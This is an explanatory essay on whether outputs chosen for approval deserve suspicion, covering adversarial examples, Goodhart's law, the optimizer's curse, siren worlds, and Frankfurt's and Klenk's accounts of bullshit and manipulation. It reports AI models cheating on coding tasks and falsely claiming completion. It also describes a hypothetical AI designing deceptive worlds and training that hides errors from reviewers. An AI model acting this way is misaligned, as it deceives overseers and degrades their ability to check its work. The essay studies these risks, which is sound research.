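# Are outputs selected for human approval suspect whatever they contain?

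## What makes an input adversarial, and why its origin might matter

In machine learning, an adversarial input is one that leads a system to judge wrongly, such as an altered photograph of a panda that a program labels a gibbon, or a junk email that gets past a spam filter. Researchers have mostly studied such inputs where somebody can look up the right answer. But people and AI systems also judge moral arguments, long-range plans and research reports, and for many of these nobody has a right answer to check against, so an error can go undetected. One proposal for such cases is to look at where the input came from, and to treat it as suspect whatever it contains if it survived because people approved of it and not because it was true or good.

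Suppose a town council receives two identical reports on whether an old bridge can carry lorries. An engineer recalculated the loads in the first (the "checked report") and sent it on because the figures proved correct. A computer program wrote the second (the "favourite") as one of several thousand, and the council received it because a panel of readers scored them all and liked this one best. Should a councillor treat the two reports differently?

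The two reports contain the same claims about the bridge, so if one is wrong, the other is too. But a councillor usually sees only one of them and has some idea of how it was chosen. A councillor who can't check the calculations might reasonably hesitate over a report chosen because people liked it, even though the checked report would have settled the matter.

Each report in this case is an *output*, meaning anything offered for judgement. The *judge* is the person or model whose verdict decides which outputs are kept. The engineer judges the checked report, and the panel judges the favourite. *Approval* is the judge's favourable verdict or score. *Quality* is what the verdict should measure, which here is being right about the bridge. If the panel gives nine out of ten to a report that deserves six, the *judging error* is three. An output's *origin* is the process that produced and selected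 it.

### Effect and origin

The word "adversarial" came into this discussion from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "panda" or "stop sign". To train one, engineers measure how wrong its answers are with a number called the loss, and keep adjusting the program's internal settings in whichever direction lowers that number. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains how the same calculation serves an attacker. The attacker leaves the settings alone, works out which way to nudge each pixel so that the loss goes up, and nudges. One pixel gets slightly darker, another slightly lighter, no person notices, and the classifier gives a wrong answer with great confidence. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the attacker's problem as

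$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

where *x* is the original photograph, *y* its correct label, *δ* the change to the pixels, *ε* the limit on the size of the change and *L* the loss.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave an early definition that emphasizes effect, in which a small, worst-case change to an input leads the model to confidently give an incorrect answer. The definition people now associate with Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, emphasizes origin. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow wrote with colleagues, defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, adopted this definition and wrote that what matters about an adversarial example is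 that "an adversary supplied it, not that the example itself ...".

The two definitions agree on the doctored panda but disagree on pictures that nobody doctored. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. For the dragonfly category, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, and removed every one that a pair of standard classifiers got right or nearly right. That left 8,925. They then limited how often any one kind of misclassification could appear, which cut the number to 1,452. Graduate students picked 80 clear pictures from these by hand. The finished collection holds 7,500 photographs across 200 categories. The team estimated that its graduate students could classify about 90 per cent of them correctly. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in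 the filtering, got about 2 per cent right.

These photographs are as adversarial as the panda in their effect, but they don't meet Goodfellow's definition, because whoever photographed the dragonfly wasn't trying to fool a classifier. The collection has a different origin from the individual photographs, since each was selected because it fooled a classifier. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90 per cent or better on everyday pictures from the same categories, so filtering lowered accuracy from around 90 per cent to around 2 without changing any pixels.

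The definitions also disagree about a doctored picture that the classifier gets right. On a literal reading, it is still adversarial by origin, because somebody designed it to cause a mistake. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures and hopes that the classifier will get one wrong. They collected real cases from users of "Not Hotdog", a smartphone app that tells people whether a photograph contains a hot dog, including a plain granola bar that the app classified as a hot dog. Someone with no wish to fool the app could take the same photograph and get the same wrong answer, but only the attacker's picture would be adversarial by origin. The two bridge reports are in the same position, which makes the definition by origin look arbitrary, at least when the question is about a single picture.

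Attending to an input's origin looks much less arbitrary when the question is how often to expect an error. A classifier's error rate on random photographs is a poor guide to its error rate when somebody else chooses the photographs. Gilmer and colleagues point to earlier work on an artificial dataset, in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in a hundred million random inputs. The search can also be simple. In *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John_Maxwell (2019) imagines a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time and an attacker who owns another, with unrelated mistakes, that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree. On about 1 input in 100 only the weaker classifier is wrong, and on about 1 in 1,000 only the stronger one is, so the weaker one is wrong in roughly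 ten disagreements out of eleven.

### Where nobody holds the label

The attacker's formula includes the correct label, *y*. Without it, the attacker has no loss to maximise and no way to count successes. For images, the label is easy to get. A picture of a panda with a few imperceptibly altered pixels is still a picture of a panda, so the altered copy keeps the original's label. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and point out that it works only for the small fraction of possible inputs that are close to something a person has already labelled.

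A long argument has no such neighbours, because changing one premise may make a sound argument unsound. A verdict on one text therefore does not carry over to a very similar one. Free text is hard to judge even in much simpler tasks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against language models, observes that success is fairly easy to define for a doctored image, whereas nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" reply from a chatbot. Researchers therefore tend to have another language model judge the reply, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too. Professional red-teamers report the same difficulty in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study. One participant ran three automatic evaluators with different criteria, hoping to even out their individual inconsistencies.

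Research can be even harder to evaluate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), consider having AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI act as people intend. They argue that much of this work consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which involves deciding which directions deserve effort and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, but distinguishes it from "conceptual" research, which is hard to check either way.

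Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has suggested that human value judgements may fail on unusual inputs much as classifiers do, working tolerably in familiar situations but becoming close to random far outside them. A classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the people who labelled its photographs, but if a person's own values are the standard, it is unclear what would make a value judgement mistaken. Dai has no formal answer, and relies on the intuition that there is less reason to count a reaction as someone's real values when the situation is wholly alien than when the reaction has long experience or careful reasoning behind it. Classifiers are usually repaired by training them on adversarial examples with correct labels. In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Dai worries that for human values people would have to supply the labels, which is slow, and unsafe if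 their judgements already contain errors of the same kind.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes direct evidence from human vision. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small alterations to images, then searched for somewhat larger ones that still fooled them. The altered pictures also changed what people reported seeing, although the alterations were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two photographs. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. But the viewers had at most 0.8 seconds to look. Somebody with a week to read a report, and a colleague to argue with, can reconsider a first impression, so it would be rash to infer a general weakness of human reasoning from this experiment.

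The definition by effect is still meaningful for values, arguments and research plans, but it is hard to apply, because we can't establish that an argument fooled its readers unless we already know it was wrong. The argument's origin may be easier to find out. For example, a councillor who knows nothing about bridges can still learn that the favourite was chosen because the panel liked it.

### Selection without a deceiver

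AI developers routinely select for approval. The simplest method, *best-of-n*, is to generate *n* outputs and keep the one that the judge scores highest. If a model writes three drafts and the judge gives them 4, 6 and 8, the user sees the 8. The favourite is selected the same way, with *n* in the thousands. Since human judges are slow and expensive, developers often replace them with a *reward model*, which is trained to predict human ratings. It learns from many pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred, and can then score a new answer that no person has read. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, changes the model that writes the outputs, rather than just picking among them, so that it produces more of the kinds of output people rate highly. If raters favour a confident tone, for example, the model's answers become more confident.

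All three use a measure, approval, as a target in place of quality, and this is the territory of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody presses on it for purposes of control. The popular version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

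- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks high scores also picks lucky noise.
- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions where the old link between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge misreads in a gale beyond its design limit.
- Causal: somebody raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades.
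- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the measure, as in the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Only the adversarial variant requires a second party with aims of its own. Suppose three drafts score 4, 6 and 8, but all deserve a 6. The judge is unbiased, and its errors of minus two, zero and plus two cancel out. Best-of-three still picks the draft that scored 8, which looks two points better than it is, even though nothing in the process was trying to impress anyone. This is the regressional variant at its mildest. Manheim and Garrabrant note that under it a high-scoring output is still likely to be better than an average one, though the score exaggerates how much better.

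A reward model can also make more systematic errors without any intent to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting answers with that model then yields longer answers that are no better. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents doing research could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments even if they aren't scheming.

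Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law. John_Maxwell thinks the analogy is only loose and that the two subjects should be kept apart, because people rarely face a choice between two options, one of which somebody has picked in order to deceive them. He is right that errors can occur without anyone intending them. But the dragonfly photographs suggest that intention matters less than he supposes, since the photographers weren't trying to deceive anyone and filtering their pictures was enough to make an adversarial set. That filter, however, had the correct labels and kept only mistakes. A panel that keeps the reports it likes will also keep good ones, to the extent that it likes them for being good. How many mistakes it keeps with them depends on how closely its preferences track quality among the few reports that score highest.

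## The case for suspecting whatever was selected for approval

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known argument for distrusting whatever a judge ranks highest. He imagined people choosing the future of the world by inspecting the candidates and picking the one they liked best. He started with a villain who designs the candidates, then argued that the danger remains without the villain.

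### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Suppose that a superintelligent AI is secretly evil. Its makers only let it design possible future worlds, each with a list of steps for bringing that world about. People inspect the designs, and if they approve of one, the makers follow the steps. The AI can't falsify the steps or interfere with them, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show. Armstrong thought this would be enough, because the AI would design a *siren world*, one that people find irresistible when they inspect it and that contains terrible suffering where they don't look.

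A siren world could hide the suffering because a world is far more complicated than any inspection of it. This holds even though Armstrong counted as part of the inspection everything people would bring to it, including their values, follow-up questions, yardsticks and clever plans for finding out what was really going on. A siren world also wouldn't have to look like paradise at first. It might seem strange and rather frightening, with a hint of something deeper. Inspectors' doubts would lead them to study it longer, and those doubts would fade as they came to feel they were learning what goodness really was.

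Even without an AI to design a siren world, people who searched through all possible worlds and ranked them by inspection would come across any siren world the AI could have designed. But the same search would also find worlds that are as good as they look, and Armstrong admitted that these might be more common. A siren world has to meet more requirements than a happy one, because it has to contain both the horrors and the machinery for concealing them. Somebody who picked at random from the top of the ranking might well get a good world.

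Armstrong's more general worry was about *marketing worlds*, his term for the worlds that do best on inspection, whether or not they hide anything evil. He thought a really good world was unlikely to be among them, because its inhabitants would be busy living well rather than impressing inspectors. He compared two superintelligences, each in charge of a world that an outside observer will rate on a scale known to both. One looks after independent, happy people and doesn't force them to do anything. The other has puppets that look human and can appear to do or feel whatever it likes. The puppeteer can expect the higher rating, since it can use every movement of every puppet to raise the score.

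One reader objected that if approval and quality peak in different places, the world with the highest approval won't be the best one, but it isn't necessarily worse than a random world that scores slightly lower. If approval is the best available estimate of quality, the top-scoring world is still the best choice. Armstrong answered that looking good and being good compete for resources. If people want apples but inspectors count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

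That answer is persuasive for a whole world, where land used for banana trees isn't available for apple trees. It is less persuasive for a bridge report, because a program can add a reassuring summary without removing any calculations from the appendix. The size of the search also matters. Armstrong thought a thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to include a siren or marketing world, so he favoured limited searches. A few thousand drafts are a tiny sample of all possible reports. Training searches many more of the possibilities, because it keeps moving the program towards whatever scored well last time.

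### Adding inspections

Armstrong argued that inspecting more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because anything that affects the ranking is already part of the inspection. If people read a summary of each world, run an automatic check on those that remain and then take a quick look themselves, the search will find worlds that have an attractive summary, pass the automatic check and look good to the person at a glance.

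Extra inspections can still help. If the council asks an engineer to recalculate the loads, a report can pass that check only if its loads are right. Other checks use only a proxy for quality, such as whether the report cites the building code or whether a second panel finds it thorough. A check like that removes some bad reports, but it also adds a criterion for the search to optimize, and a report can meet that criterion while still being wrong about the bridge.

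A second panel also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. More varied reviewers do better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.

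All seven errors that escaped were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. One paper had lost its statement about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study before running it) and its assurance that the researchers had reported every measure they took. None of the systems detected that either was missing. Litvak's first set of errors had been too easy to catch, and he made later ones harder partly by deleting text, so the result may exaggerate how often the errors that escape are omissions. He also didn't count false alarms, and nobody had adapted the papers to get past the reviewers. Even so, another reading by any of these systems would be poor evidence that a paper had left nothing out.

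### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Marketing worlds score well because of flaws in the way people inspect them. The three drafts that all deserved a 6 illustrated a milder problem, which arises even if the judge is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this problem is general. Somebody who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate would be right on average over many attempts.

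If the scores of such drafts are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of one point, the best of three drafts scores 6.85 on average. The best of ten averages 7.54, and the best of a thousand about 9.2.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't depend on the bell curve. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate. Let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

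$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $a$. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of $b$. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero. The left-hand side, the error in the estimate of the chosen option, is at least as large, so its average can't be below zero.

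The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, because then the choice depends on luck alone. If three options differ in true value by steps of one standard deviation, the chooser picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding a mistake in their simulation. With steps of three standard deviations, the overestimate almost disappears. Selection also adds to the overestimate only if the errors differ between options. If a panel gives every report an extra point, the ranking stays the same, so choosing the winner makes that error no worse.

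Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as uncertain evidence and combining it with prior knowledge. If reports of this kind usually deserve about a 6, give or take a point, and the panel's scores are also off by about a point, then a report that scores 9 probably deserves about 7.5. A councillor who knew how good such reports usually are and how reliable the panel is could make this correction without knowing how many drafts the report had beaten. Ben-Haim objects that people seldom know these things. A council that has seen only reports by engineers also can't assume that its experience applies to reports by a program trained to please panels.

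Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. His Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* describes a powerful system that pursues *U*, an approximation of what people really value, *V*. By searching for very high values of *U*, the system tends to find places where *U* is higher than *V*, even though it isn't looking for mistakes. It is especially likely to end up where the approximation is least reliable.

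One of his examples has ten possible actions. Five are each worth $10, and their estimates are typically off by $2. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. Somebody who takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten, and will lose about $17 on average. Picking an action at random would lose only $5 on average. Choosing by estimate does worse here because the bad options are also the hardest to estimate.

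More information only partly solves the problem. Yudkowsky distinguishes the system's current estimate of its target, the target its makers specified, and what the makers value. Experience brings the estimate closer to the specified target, but it doesn't bring that target closer to what the makers value. Similarly, a reward model trained on millions of ratings might predict a panel's verdicts almost perfectly. Using it to select reports would then favor those the panel overrates, instead of those a cruder model would overrate through its own errors.

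Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had convincingly worked out when Goodhart's curse applies. He credits Scott Garrabrant with a case where selection works. If scores and quality are positively correlated and together follow a normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), the option with the highest score is still the best choice and will probably be very good. Whether a wider search does harm depends on how errors and quality are distributed at the extremes.

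### Research that people have trained AI to write

The most developed recent version of the argument concerns AI systems that do safety research. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute imagine a developer that uses AI agents to find out whether its next AI will be safe. The work ends in an overall assessment of the probability that the new AI isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing aims of its own. They assume that the research agents themselves aren't scheming.

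Even so, the developer has trained the agents on human feedback, which pushes them to produce research that looks correct to human judges. On tasks that people judge well, such research usually is correct. But if people's judgement of a task is systematically flawed, the feedback will reward some mistakes, and the mistakes that remain will be the ones "that human reviewers are least likely to catch". Further training could make them even harder to spot. In most sciences, later experiments would expose many such mistakes, but here the developer might find out only after releasing a dangerous AI.

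Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons for concern that have little to do with approval. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the AI being tested. A reviewer could miss this mistake because no human colleague would make it, and would be just as likely to miss it in work that nobody had selected for approval. The argument about approval leads to a more specific prediction, that training moves errors towards the reviewers' blind spots.

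The paper doesn't measure whether this happens. It cites developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29 per cent of the time. But it adds that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch, so the figures provide little evidence about errors that reviewers miss. The paper says only that AI research that has passed review could contain more errors than human research. In one of the experiments it proposes, a team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

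People write to please reviewers too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a research community in which authors choose between work designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick signs of merit. The more reviewers rely on quick signs, the more authors gain by writing for acceptance. If that brings in more papers, reviewers have less time to check each one. For some payoffs, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with exploratory work and careful review and one without. In the second state, which nobody wanted, neither an author nor a reviewer gains by changing alone. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows how a field could get stuck but isn't evidence that any field has.

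AI work may differ from human work in how little reviewers know about how it was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process behind it, and gives the example of someone who can't follow string theory but may still trust a textbook on it because of who wrote it. Similarly, researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, but they may lack it for an AI. Carlsmith thinks evidence about the process matters more as people become less able to judge the output.

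An audit cited by Liu and colleagues gives this suspicion some support. The auditors looked for hidden flaws, such as choosing which results to report after seeing them, in the work of AI research systems. They were right 53.7 per cent of the time when they had only the finished paper, and 81.5 per cent of the time when they also had records of how the systems had produced it. But those records can expose the flaw itself, while learning only that reviewers liked a paper best gives a reader reason for caution without identifying anything wrong.

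Caution might still prevent the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear. One reader of their paper expected people to notice some poor AI research, conclude there must be more of it, and trust the rest less. A million AI papers might then change as few minds as a thousand papers by people would, and the main harm would be wasted effort. This is plausible if people lower their trust by about the right amount, but reviewers who find fewer and fewer mistakes may start to trust the research more.

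### A thousand drafts

Fewer visible mistakes can mean two very different things, as an invented example shows. A program writes 1,000 drafts of a research report. Of these, 800 are correct, 180 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a subtle one. A reviewer passes every correct draft, 10 per cent of those with obvious errors and 90 per cent of those with subtle errors. The reviewer therefore passes 836 drafts, of which 800 are correct, 18 contain an obvious error and 18 contain a subtle one.

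Before the review, 20 per cent of the thousand drafts were wrong. Of those that passed, 36 were wrong, or 4.3 per cent, so a reader is much better off picking from the accepted pile than from the full set. But subtle errors made up a tenth of all errors before the review and half of them afterwards.

Now suppose the developer trains the program on the reviewer's verdicts, and training turns every obvious error into a subtle one. The program still writes 800 correct drafts, but the other 200 all contain subtle errors, and the reviewer accepts 180 of these. The reviewer accepts 980 drafts in total, of which 18.4 per cent are wrong.

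| | Correct | Obvious error | Subtle error | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts, before training | 800 | 180 | 20 | 20% |
| Accepted, before training | 800 | 18 | 18 | 4.3% |
| All drafts, after training | 800 | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| Accepted, after training | 800 | 0 | 180 | 18.4% |

The reviewer applies the same standards throughout, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts, has risen from 18 per cent to 90. Filtering picks from existing drafts, so the reviewer's ability to catch obvious errors still helps. Training changes which drafts the program writes, and in this example it removes exactly the errors that the reviewer was good at catching. Somebody who looked only at the acceptance rate would see it rise from 84 to 98 per cent and might conclude that the program had become more accurate.

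The example assumes the worst about training. The program's best way to get drafts accepted is to write correct ones, which always pass. But a draft with an obvious error passes 10 per cent of the time and one with a subtle error 90 per cent, so hiding an obvious error helps almost as much as fixing it. If fixing errors is harder, training may mostly teach the program to hide them. If it fixed half of the obvious errors and hid the other half, the program would write 890 correct drafts, a real improvement, yet 10 per cent of the accepted drafts would be wrong. Training would have to fix about 85 per cent of the obvious errors for the accepted drafts to be as reliable as before. Real reviewers are also less thorough than the one in the example. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters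 had planted in a manuscript.

The case involves three claims of increasing strength. The *weak claim* is that outputs selected for approval are on average less good than their scores suggest. This is the optimizer's curse, and it applies to impersonal measures as well as to human judges. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce faults such as deception in other models. The agents' best method beat the best idea from experienced researchers on all seven faults where the two were compared. Its score came from standard tests rather than people's opinions, but the paper warns that the score was biased upwards because it was the highest of about 150 noisy results. Even so, for all ten faults studied, the top-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the agents had never seen.

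According to the *middle claim*, the errors left after selection are the ones the judge misses, so further approval from that judge is weak evidence that an output is correct. If the reviewer in the example rereads the 836 accepted drafts, with the same chances of catching each kind of error, about 18 wrong drafts will remain, nine in ten of them with subtle errors. The second reading still halves the number of wrong drafts, because the first missed some obvious errors. After training, no obvious errors are left, and a second reading of the 980 accepted drafts only lowers the share that are wrong from 18.4 to 16.8 per cent. If the reviewer misses the same subtle errors every time, the share doesn't fall at all.

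The *strong claim* is that beyond some point, selecting harder for approval makes outputs worse. Yudkowsky's ten actions are an example, and Armstrong expected marketing worlds to be another. The thousand drafts are not, because the program writes 800 correct ones both before and after training. The drafts would get worse only if the reviewer sometimes preferred a wrong one to a right one. Suppose the reviewer passes only 80 per cent of correct drafts, because they tend to include caveats about what isn't known, but still passes 90 per cent of drafts with subtle errors. Before training, 676 drafts pass, of which 640 are correct. If training fully optimised for the reviewer's approval, the program would end up writing only drafts with subtle errors, and the reviewer would pass 900 of the thousand.

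## The view that indifference to truth is itself the fault

The reasons for suspicion so far have all concerned error. Armstrong would not object to a marketing world that was as good as it looked. But some philosophers object to things made to please even when they contain no mistakes. Harry Frankfurt argues in *On Bullshit* (1988, first published in 1986) that speech is bullshit when the speaker doesn't care whether it is true, so even a true statement can qualify.

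### A perfect counterfeit

Frankfurt recounts how the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein visited a friend, Fania Pascal, after she had her tonsils out. She said she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel awful. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected because she wasn't trying to describe her feelings accurately. Frankfurt finds Wittgenstein's reaction absurdly intolerant, but he takes this lack of concern for accuracy to be the essence of bullshit.

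A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose. Some of it may be true, just as a counterfeit may be an exact copy of the real thing. Frankfurt writes that what is wrong with a counterfeit is "not what it is like, but how it ...". Bullshit can also be carefully made. He finds skilled craftsmen in advertising, public relations and politics who use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word right. A panel that scores several thousand bridge reports could be used in the same way.

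Bullshitters also pretend to be trying to tell the truth. Frankfurt contrasts this with a bull session, in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex and everyone understands that they may not mean what they say. In the bridge case, Frankfurt's charge seems to fit if the program's owner passes the favourite off as an ordinary engineering report. If the owner instead tells the council that a panel picked it because they liked it, there is no pretence and the charge no longer applies, even though the report is just as likely to be wrong.

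Frankfurt doesn't estimate how often bullshit is false. He warns that people who say whatever suits them may lose the habit of attending to the facts, and that liars are less likely to lose it. That prediction is about what a speaker will say later, so it leaves open whether the present statement is true.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a similar idea about influence, on which being open about the method isn't enough to avoid manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he defines an action as manipulative if the manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. A meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers only wanted people to open the app more often, but not if the designers chose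 them because they help people see why they might want to meditate. Klenk notes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this resembles Frankfurt's view, with disregard for reasons in place of disregard for truth.

Klenk gives examples of open manipulation to challenge a popular alternative view, that manipulation is influence the target doesn't notice. That view would distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both usually open. In one example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may see what he is doing. In another, an expert in online advertising sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why, but still starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

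Klenk also objects to what the definition implies. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride isn't manipulating the buyer once the buyer sees through it, even by luck. Whether he is manipulating would depend on how alert the buyer is. Victims would seem partly to blame for not noticing, and governments might teach the public to spot tricks when they should be regulating the people who use them. A defender could reply that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk grants that this would resolve the salesman case, but it doesn't resolve the case of the father.

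In papers from 2020 to 2022, Klenk mostly described manipulation as "careless" influence. Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he changed the term to "indifferent" because "careless" suggested laziness. Manipulators often plan with great care, and are indifferent only to whether they reveal reasons. A second change matters more for AI. The earlier definition depends on the manipulator's aim, but Klenk now also allows a reading in terms of function, meaning what a method of influence is there to do. YouTube's recommendations have the function of keeping people watching, even if nobody at the company intended their effect on a particular viewer.

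Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives an example very close to best-of-n. Software shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and automatically installs whichever sells most. The winner may contain a trick, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. The site's owner never meant to trick anyone, but may still be acting manipulatively by not caring how the page gets people to buy.

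This view could count too much as manipulation. Klenk admits that all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good uses from bad. He had already accepted that many ordinary sales would count, and replied that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents often manipulate small children, for example, and lovers may manipulate each other harmlessly. But then we can't conclude that anyone did wrong just because a process is manipulative. We also have to know what people in that setting owe each other. Someone who sends a safety report to a council, for instance, presumably owes the council reasons.

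### Does training on approval make a model indifferent?

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies Frankfurt's idea to language models without assuming that they have motives, and attributes their indifference to truth to RLHF. According to DeVilling, raters prefer fluent, complete and confident answers and mark down "I don't know", so training pushes models towards confident answers whether or not they have grounds for them. In one exchange, a user asked a model for the time in Tokyo and it answered 3:47 p.m., then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no real-time access. DeVilling calls this "bullshit without bullshitter" and blames a reward system in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer doesn't raise its reward.

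Taken literally, that is too strong. Developers often tell raters to reward accuracy, and a rater who spots a false statement has reason to mark it down. DeVilling concedes that Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, includes truthfulness among its written principles. DeVilling also claims only that raters *often* prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is right, and offers no new data. Klenk cites contrary evidence from Ouyang and colleagues, whose model, trained on human rankings, gave more truthful answers than GPT-3, which hadn't had this training.

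How indifferent the reward is to truth depends on which errors the judge can detect. In the example of the thousand drafts, correcting an obvious error raised a draft's chance of acceptance by 90 percentage points, while correcting a subtle one raised it by only 10. If the reviewer had missed every subtle error, correcting one would not have raised that chance at all, and DeVilling's description would have been right about those errors. The same training can reward truth strongly on one question and not at all on another. Telling raters to value accuracy helps only with mistakes they can find.

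DeVilling is more persuasive about tone. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions, puts its chance of being right at 70 per cent each time, and gets 35 right. Its estimates are accurate, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers never learn about them. Even the 35 correct replies convey more certainty than the model had grounds for. DeVilling proposes to measure this with a ratio,

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

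where the top line is how confidently the outputs state their claims, on average, and the bottom line is how well the evidence supports them. A value near 1 means that the two match, and a value far above 1 means that the outputs overclaim. The paper leaves open how to measure the support. But anyone who managed it could compare an answer's wording with the evidence for it, without needing to know whether anyone had selected the answer for approval.

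### True reports from an indifferent process

The hardest case for this view is a process that reliably produces true, well-reasoned outputs although nobody involved cares about truth for its own sake. Suppose the panel had consisted of engineers who recalculated every load and gave high scores only to reports with correct figures. They did this only for the fee, and the program's owner only wanted to sell reports. After training on their scores, the program gets the loads right 99 times in 100. A conscientious engineer working alone gets them right 95 times in 100. A councillor who wants to know whether lorries can cross a bridge should rely on the program rather than the engineer.

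Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), an essay on the anniversary edition of Frankfurt's book, makes a similar point about doctors, whose sincerity matters to a patient only insofar as it helps them cure. On the essay's reading, Frankfurt also implies that when bullshit is true, it is true only by luck. The program's reports would then not be bullshit, because their accuracy is no accident. Frankfurt's own wording allows for this, since he says that the bullshitter ignores the facts except where they affect his chances of getting away with what he says. With these engineers on the panel, the facts always affect those chances.

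Philosophers disagree about people in a similar position. In *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, Cova (2024) imagines a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth. He knows that only a true theory will win, so he examines his evidence scrupulously and changes the theory to fit it. Cova thinks it would be very strange to call the theory bullshit. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment at all but finds that voters do, so she gives them arguments for protecting it and wins office. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although her arguments are good and her conclusion is true.

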